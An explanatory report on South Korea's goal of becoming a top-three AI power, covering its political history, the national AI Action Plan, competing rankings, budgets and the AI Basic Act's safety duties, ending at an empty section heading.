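# "AI 3대 강국" (AI G3): South Korea's goal of becoming a top-three AI power, and what it means for AI safety policy

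## What does "AI 3대 강국" mean, and where did it come from?

"AI 3대 강국" (*AI sam-dae gangguk*) is the South Korean government's slogan for its aim of making the country one of the world's top three in artificial intelligence. English-language reports usually translate it as "top three AI powers" or "AI G3". President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, made it a presidential goal in April 2024. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party kept the goal after taking office in June 2025, and it is now the stated vision of the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The government pursues it alongside the AI Basic Act, a general AI law in force since 22 January 2026 that combines support for industry with safety duties. In September and October 2026, these two aims came into conflict in a public argument over whether to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

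### The words and their variants

"AI 3대 강국" (*AI sam-dae gangguk*) literally means "AI three major powers". *Sam* means "three", and *dae* means "great" or "major" and marks off a set when it follows a number. *Gangguk*, literally "strong country", is the ordinary word for a power. "AI 3강" (*sam-gang*, "three strong") is a shorter form, and "AI G3" follows the pattern of G7 and G20.

The phrase "3대 강국" suggests membership of a group more than a position in a ranking. Korean can state a rank more plainly with the suffix *wi*, as the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Korea AI Action Plan, 2026) does for "physical AI" (AI that runs robots, vehicles and other machines), where the aim is "1위", first place, by 2030. For AI as a whole, the committee wrote "3대 강국" instead. "G3" reads more like a rank, because the South Korean government's *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (AI-Semiconductor Initiative,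 2024) puts "AI G3" next to "G1" in low-power AI chips, where "G1" means first place.

If the United States and China hold the top two positions, only one place in the top three is left. Ha Jung-woo, Lee's first senior secretary for AI, described two ways South Korea could still reach the goal in a December 2025 interview with the Asia Business Daily. He put the country in a "third group" behind the two leaders, together with the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Singapore, and said it could become the clear number three. If that proved difficult, he added, it could form a "Top Three Alliance" with other middle powers. The alliance would be much easier, because a government that leads or joins one could declare the goal met without having overtaken Britain or France.

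### Third place before the slogan

The South Korean government was aiming for third place before Yoon's presidency. Its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), drafted under President Moon Jae-in, set a target of ranking third in the world by 2030 in digital competitiveness, which the Swiss business school IMD measures and in which South Korea then ranked tenth. For AI itself, the target was to raise the country's technology from 82 to 95 per cent of the American level. The 2019 document was therefore not the first statement of the top-three AI goal, though it did get ministries used to aiming for third place.

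Yoon's government set a new target for AI in its Digital Strategy of 28 September 2022. According to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces Digital Strategy*, the strategy aimed to raise South Korea's AI competitiveness from sixth place to third by 2027, and brought forward the existing digital competitiveness goal from 2030 to the same year. The phrase itself was in use by late January 2023, when Prime Minister Han Duck-soo chaired a National Data Policy Committee meeting on follow-up plans to the strategy, as the Aju Business Daily reported. He promised a leap "toward one of the world's top three AI powerhouses" by 2027, according to Kazinform's *S. Korea aims to become one of the world's top 3 AI powerhouses*, which carried a report from the Korean news agency Yonhap. The deadline stayed the same when "third" became "one of the top three", which suggests that officials did not see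 much difference between them.

### Yoon makes it a presidential goal

In April 2024 the phrase moved in three steps from ministry targets to the centre of presidential policy. On 4 April the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) launched a public-private council on AI strategy. The minister and Yeom Jae-ho, a university president, chaired it jointly, and its members included 23 private experts. Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* says the council was meant to bring business and government together to make the country one of the top three AI powers. Its remit included ethics and the safe use of AI as well as chips, research and talent.

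Five days later, at a meeting on the semiconductor industry, Yoon said South Korea would become one of the "G3" in AI technology. He also promised to upgrade the new council to a National AI Committee that he would personally oversee, the Asia Business Daily reported.

The AI-Semiconductor Initiative of 25 April turned the speech into a programme. It argued that South Korea already led the world in memory chips, that the next wave of AI would need chips that use less power, and that taking first place in those chips would bring the country into the AI G3. The South Korean government also argued that only the United States, China and South Korea had a complete AI industry, with domestic clouds, chips and models on the supply side and large-scale AI services in business and government on the demand side. By that measure, South Korea was already in the top three, but the measure is generous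 because it is based on whether each part exists, regardless of quality.

Safety was one of the programme's nine technology tasks. Researchers were to work on explaining how models reach their results, detecting deepfakes, and "alignment", meaning techniques that let people keep control of highly capable and autonomous systems. The ministries justified the task partly by calling AI safety a precondition for lasting innovation and for gaining an edge over other countries.

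Yoon opened the National AI Committee, which he chaired, on 26 September 2024. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), the committee had thirty private members, ten ministers and two senior presidential aides, and one of its five subcommittees dealt with safety and trust. In his speech, Yoon listed six countries that experts recognised as AI powers: the United States, China, Singapore, France, the United Kingdom and South Korea. He said that entering the top three was "not impossible". He was more cautious than the ministries had been in April, because he counted three rivals for the place left after the United States and China.

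He also set a deadline of 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, though his office's English account of the same event gives no year. None of the April statements had put a clear deadline on the goal. Smart City Korea's account of the council mentions none, the speech of 9 April gave 2027 as the end date for 9.4 trillion won of investment, and the ministries behind the initiative wrote only that the next three years were a "golden time" that would decide the contest. So the deadline Yoon announced in September 2024 was the one from the Digital Strategy two years earlier, and it fell in the year his single five-year term would have ended.

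### Lee keeps it

After Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee kept the AI G3 goal in his own election campaign and attached a much larger sum to it, 100 trillion won over five years. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025), a commentary from an Australian policy institute, pointed out that it was unclear where the money would come from. Once elected, Lee appointed people from the companies that would have to build the technology. Ha had run the AI Innovation Centre at Naver, the country's main search company, and the new science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had headed AI research at LG.

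It helped that presidents from different parties had set similar targets. Moon, a Democrat, had aimed for third place in digital competitiveness, and Yoon had aimed for third place in AI. Ha said in his December interview that he hoped people would treat the goal as a national task beyond party lines.

Lee enlarged the committee, renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee, and opened it on 8 September 2025. (English versions of the name vary. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) calls the body covered by Article 7 of the AI Basic Act the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy".) At the opening, Lee called the top-three vision "not just a hopeful slogan" but a "core survival strategy", as Financial News' *President Lee* (2025) reported. He said the country could become a leader or remain a "chaser" at risk of obsolescence, and that hesitating would bring technological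 dependency, industrial decline and deeper inequality. Yoon had used language nearly as strong a year earlier, when he said that AI would determine the fate of the country, so Lee mainly added the warning about inequality.

His government would pursue the vision on four principles:

- AI for everyone: AI that is easy to obtain and use and puts people first, with the state making sure that it does not widen the gap for disadvantaged groups.
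- Public and private sectors as "one team", in which companies lead and the government supports them with investment.
- A society whose whole system is friendly to AI, with laws and institutions redesigned "from the perspective of AI negative".
- Balanced development, so that AI industries, infrastructure and training benefit the regions.

None of the four, in Financial News' account, concerns the hazards of powerful AI systems. The first comes closest, but its subject is fairness.

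Lee very probably used "AI negative" to mean that new uses of AI should be lawful by default and that the state should have to justify any exception, though in English the phrase sounds like hostility to the technology. He did not define it in the remarks that Financial News reported, so this is an inference from how Korean officials use the word. In Korean regulation, a "positive" system allows companies to do only what the law lists as permitted, while a "negative" system allows whatever the law does not list as forbidden. Moon used the term in an October 2019 speech, which the South Korean government printed at the front of that year's strategy, and explained it as "approve first, regulate later". The law firm Shin & Kim's *정부 전 부처 합동 '인공지능(AI) 국가전략' 발표* (2019) also highlighted a comprehensive switch to negative regulation for AI as one of the strategy's measures. A negative system can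 have a short or long list of prohibitions, and Lee did not say in those remarks what he would put on it.

### The Action Plan: one vision, three pillars, twelve fields

The committee set the direction of its plan on the day it opened. Its subcommittees and task forces then held about a hundred meetings in three months, and the committee presented a draft on 15 December 2025, its hundredth day, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day* reported. The final version followed in February 2026 and also serves as the three-year master plan that Article 6 of the AI Basic Act provides for.

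The National AI Strategy Committee placed three "policy pillars" and twelve strategic fields under the vision "AI 3대 강국 도약", a leap into the top three AI powers.

| Pillar | Fields |
|---|---|
| Building an ecosystem for AI innovation | 1. "AI highway" (computing, data and security)<br>2. Next-generation AI technology<br>3. AI talent<br>4. AI models<br>5. AI regulatory innovation |
| Transforming the whole country with AI | 6. Industry<br>7. Public sector<br>8. Regions<br>9. AI-based cultural power<br>10. AI-based defence power |
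| Contributing to a global "AI basic society" | 11. AI basic society (welfare, work, education and health care)<br>12. Global AI initiative |

The fields contain 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a due date. The science ministry has 121 of the recommendations, far more than any other body. Ministries were to finish 81 recommendations by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year. These assignments and deadlines make the document much more practical than the speeches that preceded it.

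The title of the fifth field pairs regulation with "innovation". Its summary is about making it easier to train AI on original personal data and copyrighted works without infringing rights or leaving users in legal doubt. For example, where no market exists for a type of work, developers could use it for training first and pay afterwards, unless the owner has refused. This is close to Moon's "approve first, regulate later" and gives some idea of what "AI negative" could mean in practice.

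No pillar or field has "safety" in its title, but three of the eleven tasks under the "AI highway" deal with security. They include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could create.

The deadline is less clear under Lee than it was under Yoon. The committee's summary gives no year for the vision. A task on founding a national superintelligence institute sets a 2030 deadline for one version of it, "AI 기술 3강" (top three in AI *technology*). Digital Watch's *South Korea sets ambition to become AI leader*, a short undated notice, gives 2028 as the deadline for the general goal.

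### From "top three" to "irreplaceable"

On 24 July 2026, Lee used different language in a speech to Korean and foreign business leaders in California, which his office published as the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He committed South Korea to becoming an "irreplaceable pillar" of the global AI supply chain, above all through its memory chips; creating new markets by putting AI to use faster than any other country; serving as a hub through which more countries could take part in AI; and working for responsible, human-centred AI. On the last point, he mentioned the AI Basic Act and the country's efforts to put safe and trustworthy systems into use. The speech does not use the phrase "top three", but the omission may mean little, since Lee was asking companies to invest, and investors have more reason to care about a dependable supplier than about a national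 ranking.

Five weeks later, on 30 August, Ha joined the two ideas. He wrote that South Korea should be an "irreplaceable nation" in the core AI supply chain, "going beyond the top three AI powers". He became full-time vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee the same day. The source is Money Today's *'Second Term of the National AI Strategy Committee' Lee Jae-myung*. Its machine-translated English text has the president's name where Ha's should be, but the career it describes, at Naver and then as the first presidential secretary for AI, is Ha's.

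"Beyond" keeps the old goal, but a country can rank third without being irreplaceable, if buyers can find everything it supplies elsewhere. It can also be indispensable as a maker of memory chips and still rank well below third in AI models. Ha made a similar argument in December 2025, before the new wording appeared. He told the Asia Business Daily that no other country had South Korea's combination of energy infrastructure, memory chips, AI processors, data centres, language models and industrial robots. He argued that countries wary of depending on China might therefore choose Korean systems even if these cost a little more or performed slightly worse.

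## How would anyone know whether South Korea is in the top three?

Neither Yoon's government nor Lee's appears to have published an official test for the top-three goal. Yoon named 2027 as the target year but did not say how the ranking would be measured. Both governments set targets for parts of the goal. The AI-Semiconductor Initiative came with a list of performance targets for each task, and the Action Plan sets deadlines. Ministries could meet all of these and still not know whether South Korea had passed Britain or France, because its rank also depends on what other countries do.

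Officials have instead offered their own measures. In a March 2026 interview for Financial News' *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lim Moon-young, then vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said the concrete outcome would be Korean companies comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. He wanted them to outgrow the country's big exporters of chips, ships and cars, so that people could feel that AI had become the leading industry. He put OpenAI's value at $840 billion and Anthropic's at $380 billion, and cited Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage, three Korean "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion), as signs of promise. This is a very demanding test, and Lim set no date for meeting it.

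Other targets are more precise but narrower. The Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*, a June 2026 review of Lee's first year, lists two. The government wants at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips for training and running AI models) by the end of 2030, and in May the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, raised the figure to 260,000. It also wants a Korean model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps replacing the model behind ChatGPT, so that target means little without a fixed version and a fixed test.

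By August 2026, some officials thought South Korea was already in the top three. On 18 August, Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung spoke of its "position as one of the world's three leading AI powers" (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Eight days later, his minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the country was now a serious competitor but that satisfaction was "still far off", according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* (2026). Both could be right if South Korea is third but far behind the top two.

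### Third place with a tenth of the leader's total

In April 2026 the science ministry publicised a count of "notable" AI models that put South Korea third in the world. The count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Epoch AI, an American non-profit, supplied the data. Its researchers pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so one model can count for more than one country. Stanford also warns that the list is not comprehensive.

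For 2025, Stanford counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. The United States and China account for 90 per cent of these 89 entries, and South Korea for just under 6 per cent.

Given the other totals, South Korea would have ranked third with anywhere from 2 to 29 models. Its rank therefore shows only that it had more models than the four countries or territories with one each. OpenAI alone had 19 models on the list, nearly four times South Korea's five. LG AI Research had four of those five, so third place depended mostly on one company.

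The science ministry asked Stanford to check for missing models, and announced on 23 April that the Korean count would rise from five to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came from the national AI model project, the state-backed competition to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). The revision brings South Korea to 16 per cent of the American total but does not change its rank. Small counts are easily changed by omissions, and this one grew by more than half in ten days after a recheck of existing models. Still, South Korea made real progress from 2024, when the count was 40 American models, 15 Chinese and one South Korean, according to Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*.

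Dividing by population makes South Korea look much stronger. The country had 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people in the same Stanford report, against 6.95 for China and 4.68 for the United States, according to The Korea Times (2026). But Luxembourg came second with 12.25, so a high per-capita figure does not necessarily indicate a major AI power.

### Other measures, other ranks

The best evidence for the top-three claim is the quality of South Korea's models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on its Intelligence Index. *AAII* (Kim Hyun-ah, 2026) reported that on 26 August 2026 the company said South Korea held "a clear third place". Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47, ahead of models from Upstage (42), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31). The science ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside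 the United States and China.

Ha Jung-woo, who was about to succeed Lim at the committee, went further and said South Korea was second, ahead of the United States, if one counted only open-weight models, which anyone can download. That comparison leaves out the strongest American systems, which their developers keep closed. To give a rough idea of the gap with the leaders, Kim Hyun-ah said that Korean models have about 300 to 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while the largest American ones have several trillion. Ha and Lim both acknowledged that the index did not settle the matter.

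Broader indices also compare chips, skills, laws and public services, and their results vary a lot. On 20 October 2026, *Execution, Not Ambition, Now Separates AI Economies* (2026), by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), announced that Japan and South Korea had joined BCG's top tier, the "AI Pioneers". BCG advises governments, so it has a commercial interest in the message that state action works. It assessed more than 75 economies on 33 indicators. These cover exposure, meaning how much AI is likely to affect a country's industries and jobs, and readiness to benefit from AI (Lee Na-yeon, *한국 'AI 선도국' 진입*, 2026).

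BCG's top tier consists of the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. This puts South Korea level with several of the countries it would have to beat to reach the top three. BCG's result is also not fully independent of Stanford's. Gibson (2026) noted in *Africa moves from AI ambition to action* that BCG cited South Korea's place in the AI Index's model count when explaining the country's promotion. Gibson also wrote that Singapore gets its most advanced models from abroad and concentrates on using them. A count of domestically made models would miss most of what Singapore is trying to do.

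Oxford Insights, a British policy consultancy, placed South Korea lower, at eighth of 195 in its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China*. South Korea scored 96 out of 100 for policy, above the United States, but came 17th for AI infrastructure and 30th for the use of AI in public services. It had ranked third a year earlier, so if this index had been the official test, South Korea would have met the goal in 2024, under Yoon, and missed it in 2025, under Lee. Most of that fall may come from a change of method, because Oxford Insights overhauled the index between the two editions.

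Stanford has a second ranking, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines 42 indicators in eight areas. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gave the 2025 scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea, which came fourth. South Korea had been seventh in the previous edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*. The 2025 scores used 2024 data (Republic World, 2025), so they predate most of the Korean models discussed above. An opinion piece in the trade press, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), put South Korea second but the United States tenth, so its index probably measures something other than what Korean politicians mean by an AI power.

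Some Korean experts would judge countries by how well they use AI. Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor of computing at KAIST, argued for this at an April 2025 forum on the top-three goal (Korean Academy of Science and Technology, *AI 3대 강국을 향한 우리의 전략*, 2025). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* ranks countries by the estimated share of working-age people who use AI. South Korea rose from 25th to 18th in the second half of 2025. The United States, which leads in building AI, was 24th, so it would not be in the top three by this measure.

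Figures for business use of AI depend heavily on the definition. Chang cites an international comparison in which 28 per cent of Korean companies with ten or more employees used AI, the highest share in the OECD. A stricter Korean survey of firms with at least 50 employees put the share at 6 per cent in 2023.

### What the goal has bought

The top-three goal has brought in a lot of public money, though the annual figures do not all cover the same thing. The Korea Times (2024) reported the budget for 2025, and Chang reported the government's proposal for 2026. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported the 2027 budget that the National Assembly passed on 2 December 2026.

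| Year | AI budget | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8 trillion won (up from 1.4 trillion in 2024) | Whole government |
| 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | Whole government, as proposed |
| 2027 | 9.4 trillion won | Science ministry only, about 32% of its budget |

The 9.4 trillion figure covers only the science ministry, so the drop from 10.1 trillion is not a cut. The fivefold jump from 2025 to 2026 may overstate the increase if officials counted more kinds of spending as AI. Funding has still clearly grown, since the science ministry alone now has as much for one year as Yoon promised in April 2024 for the whole period to 2027.

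Part of the money goes to the national AI model project, which Chang expected to cost about 530 billion won by 2027. The science ministry began in 2025 with five teams, and in January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Motif then joined through an extra selection round. On 18 August the ministry cut Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

Eight days after the ministry removed Motif, Artificial Analysis named Motif's model the best in the country, which is awkward for the top-three claim. The ministry's scoring explains how this could happen. Lee Gyu-lee reported that benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert reviews 35 and user evaluations 25. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5 with the users. So a team that came first on benchmarks could lead a rival by at most 4 points there and trail by up to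 7.4 across the other two categories. Ryu said Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application. This scoring is a reasonable way to choose a model for Korean businesses to adopt, but a poor way to find the one that would rank highest on performance.

On 25 August Bae told the cabinet that the elimination format, which the ministry had chosen because GPUs were scarce, probably could not continue. On 2 October Ryu announced its replacement for the most ambitious work, a separate project for 2027 to develop frontier models (the most capable at a given time). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, nearly nine times the expected cost of the earlier project. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion is for training data.

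The state would take an equity stake, possibly in a new company that brings the leading developers together, so that the public could share in any profits. Ryu said the developers had told the ministry they could not compete at the frontier without pooling resources. He and the companies agreed that the race changed in April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. However, the stated target is to match the leading Chinese open-source models, which would be consistent with a secure third place.

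The older competition will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. The ministry plans to choose two finalists by the end of 2026 and give each 1,000 GPUs for 2027. The finalists can then join the frontier project or keep developing their own models for industry.

### Doubts about money, talent and coordination

The government has answered doubts about Lee's campaign pledge partly with a growth fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years, but Chang describes it as a fund for advanced strategic industries in general, so AI will get only a share. Raising private money is the harder problem. Private AI investment in South Korea was 1.3 billion dollars in 2024, compared with 9.3 billion in China and 109.1 billion in the United States. Companies in the frontier project must match the state's 4.7 trillion won (about 3.5 billion dollars). If that means won for won,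 they will have to find more than two and a half times what all private investors put into Korean AI in 2024.

Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, told Kim Dong-won that the state should become the first customer of Korean AI companies. He wants ministries to build fewer chatbots of their own and buy commercial services instead, so that start-ups have a sales record to show other clients.

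On talent, The Strategist reported in July 2025 that South Korea was fourth from last among OECD countries at keeping its AI experts, many of whom leave for Japan, North America and Europe. In February 2025, while Yoon was suspended from office, the science ministry had already admitted in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) that the country had too few top researchers and far too little computing power for high-performance models, and that its technology was more than a year behind that of the United States. Lee's government has since shifted the focus of seven universities from software to AI and promised to recruit 200 researchers from home and abroad. The new university places will produce more graduates, but they give experienced researchers no particular reason to stay.

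In its one-year review, The Asia Business Daily identified coordination between ministries as the main weakness. It credited the government with progress on GPUs, 13,000 of which were already going into use, and with a law to speed up the building of AI data centres. The committee reported that 288 of the Action Plan's 326 recommendations were on schedule in the first quarter of 2026 and that the other 38 needed more work. On 1 June, its public dashboard listed 110 projects as at risk because they were close to or past their deadlines. Most of those projects involved several ministries. The two counts are compatible, since a project near its deadline can still finish on time, but the dashboard better shows where delays are likely.

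Ha and Lim, who were in charge of coordination, had also both given up their posts within a year to run in by-elections. Ha lost his race and returned only in August. A government official told the newspaper that the science ministry was short of staff.

Lim had answered the general criticism in his March interview, before he left. He agreed that ministries tended to keep their work separate from one another's, and said the committee would regularly check their progress against the Action Plan. The results would count in the government's annual performance evaluation and affect each ministry's budget. He promised the committee would report the first results to the president and the public at the end of 2026.

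## How does the AI Basic Act balance promotion and safety?

The AI Basic Act promotes AI mostly by directing the government to support it, and deals with safety mostly by placing duties on companies. But when the Act took effect in January 2026, the science ministry believed that the heavier duties did not apply to any Korean service or to any model in the world, and it put off most enforcement for at least a year.

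### Nineteen bills and the top-three goal

The first bill for a basic law on AI reached the National Assembly in July 2020. The Act that passed on 26 December 2024 merged 19 later bills. Members introduced all 19 after a new Assembly began in May 2024, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). The law firm's Korean edition lists five bills from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two joint bills. The merged text cleared the science committee on 26 November and the judiciary committee on 17 December.

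Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, called the Act an important milestone towards becoming a top-three AI power, according to the science ministry's release on its passage. He expected it to reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the Enforcement Decree, which fills in the Act's details, would help in "solidifying our position as one of the world's top three AI powers".

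The goal could have shaped the law, since all 19 bills came after Yoon's speech of April 2024. However, lawmakers were already citing international competition before then. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) translates a separate AI liability bill from February 2023, whose sponsors called AI a matter of "national survival" and pointed to the race between the United States, China and the EU. Opposition members also introduced most of the merged bills, and they had little reason to base laws on a president's slogan.

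*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the Act's aims as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. The purpose clause does not mention any ranking. The top-three goal probably had little influence on the Act's passage, because both parties already wanted the law. It has had more influence since the Act passed, as the vision of the first master plan under it.

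### Seventeen articles against ten

As amended in January 2026, the Act has 17 articles on technology and industry in Chapter III and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness in Chapter IV (Articles 27 to 36), according to the contents list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English translation (KLRI, 2026). Chapter III consists of the original 14 articles (Articles 13 to 26) and three additions (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3).

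This count is weak evidence of what the Act puts first, because articles can range from a single sentence to several pages of duties, and the chapters mix promotion and safety. Article 13, in the industry chapter, supports research on safety functions and privacy. Article 30, in the ethics chapter, offers small companies help with the cost of voluntary certification, which is partly industrial policy. The legal basis for the AI Safety Institute is in Chapter II, separate from both.

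Chapters III and IV of the Act differ in what they oblige people to do. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, goes through the Act article by article. Most of Chapter III either allows the government to fund something or requires it to make a policy. Article 16 lets the government help businesses pay for AI, Article 17 requires it to give smaller companies priority, and Article 25 directs it to promote AI data centres. These articles can benefit companies but impose no duties on them. In Chapter IV, Articles 27 to 30 are also voluntary for companies, but most of the remaining six impose duties.

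The balance depends on more than legal force, because the government can spend very large sums under an article that only permits support. Yang Seung-yeop (2025) wrote in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that the Act combines a European emphasis on rights with an American emphasis on industry, and leans somewhat towards industry. The science ministry would probably agree, since it wrote in its November 2025 release that it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating".

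### Notices and labels

Article 31, on transparency, affects the most companies. A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. It must also label the output of generative AI, and it must label deepfakes in a way that people can clearly recognise, taking into account factors such as the user's age.

The Enforcement Decree makes the labelling rules fairly flexible. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that a chatbot can use a logo or an on-screen notice. Output that people can download or share needs either a visible or audible mark, or a machine-readable mark with a text or voice notice. The duties apply to the provider of the AI service, so a person who uses it to make a picture does not have to label it. Companies are exempt where the use of AI is obvious or where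 they use the system only for internal business, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

Transparency is also what companies ask about most. The Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about Article 31.

### High-performance AI: three conditions

Article 32 applies to high-performance AI. A system must meet all three of the following conditions, according to Digital Today's report of the ministry's announcement on 21 January 2026:

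- Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) in total.
- It applies cutting-edge AI technology.
- Its level of risk could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights.

The provider must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the science minister. The ministry said the aim was to prevent major damage if very advanced AI became uncontrollable. Companies do not need the ministry's approval before releasing a model.

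The ministry followed American practice in setting the computing threshold at 10^26. In its November 2025 release, it noted that California uses the same figure, while the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

A common way to estimate training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For an illustrative model with 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

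6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1/35 of the threshold. If one of the largest Korean models, with about 750 billion parameters, used all of them for every token, it would reach 10^26 after training on about 22 trillion tokens, only 50% more than in the first example. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only that share. A model of the same size that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about 220 trillion tokens.

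If the 10,000 chips planned for the frontier model project each sustain 2 × 10^15 operations per second, together they will perform 2 × 10^19 per second and reach the threshold of 10^26 in about 58 days. On this assumption, the project could produce a Korean model that meets the first condition in 2027. A team with 1,000 chips running at the same speed would need about 19 months.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Leading American companies already had clusters much larger than 10,000 chips, so this view probably depended on the second and third conditions as well as the first. Those two conditions have no numerical threshold, so the ministry has a lot of discretion over whether Article 32 applies to anyone.

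### High-impact AI: a listed area and a serious effect

Articles 33 to 35 depend on how people use an AI system, whatever its size. The Act lists ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations
- judgements such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- public bodies' decisions about citizens
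- the assessment of school pupils

The Enforcement Decree can add other areas. A system in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a very large model in a listed area could come under both sets of rules.

Under Article 33, companies decide for themselves whether their system qualifies as high-impact AI. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30. If the system qualifies, Article 34 requires the company to plan how it will manage risks and explain the system's results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records for five years. The company must also publish the main points of these measures. Companies that meet similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital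 medical products, do not have to repeat them.

Article 35 is weaker. Shin & Kim wrote that companies must only "endeavor" to assess effects on fundamental rights, though ITIF describes the assessment as a requirement. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which gives companies a commercial incentive to carry one out.

A large exception covers systems in which a person intervenes in the final decision, because the ministry regards these as controllable. A program that ranks thousands of job applicants might therefore fall outside the rules if a manager approves the final list, even if the manager rarely changes it. Human supervision is one of the duties in Article 34, so a company could avoid the other duties by providing it. According to Jie, the government said in January that no Korean service was high-impact, though fully autonomous vehicles could be in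 the future.

Companies still find the category of high-impact AI unclear. The ministry is revising its guideline on the category and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026).

### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Shin & Kim's two summaries show that only some breaches lead directly to a fine:

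| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
| Failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, for large foreign providers | Fine |
| Failing to label AI output | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| Failing to meet the safety duties for high-performance or high-impact AI | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |

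A company that forgets a notice can therefore be fined sooner than one that skips the risk assessment for a very powerful model. A fine of 30 million won is too small to deter companies that can afford to train such models. Bad publicity and the loss of government contracts would probably matter more.

The ministry is not imposing even these fines during the grace period, which began on 22 January 2026 and lasts at least one year. It has also suspended most investigations, but can still open one in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's report of the ministry's announcement, Shin & Kim's summary and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Jie, however, wrote that there would be no investigations.

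The ministry does not appear to have announced an extension by early December 2026. Officials said in January that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and the market. They described it as lasting "at least one year", so it need not end on 22 January 2027. If the new guideline on high-impact AI is late, they will have a good reason to extend it.

### Too blunt or too weak?

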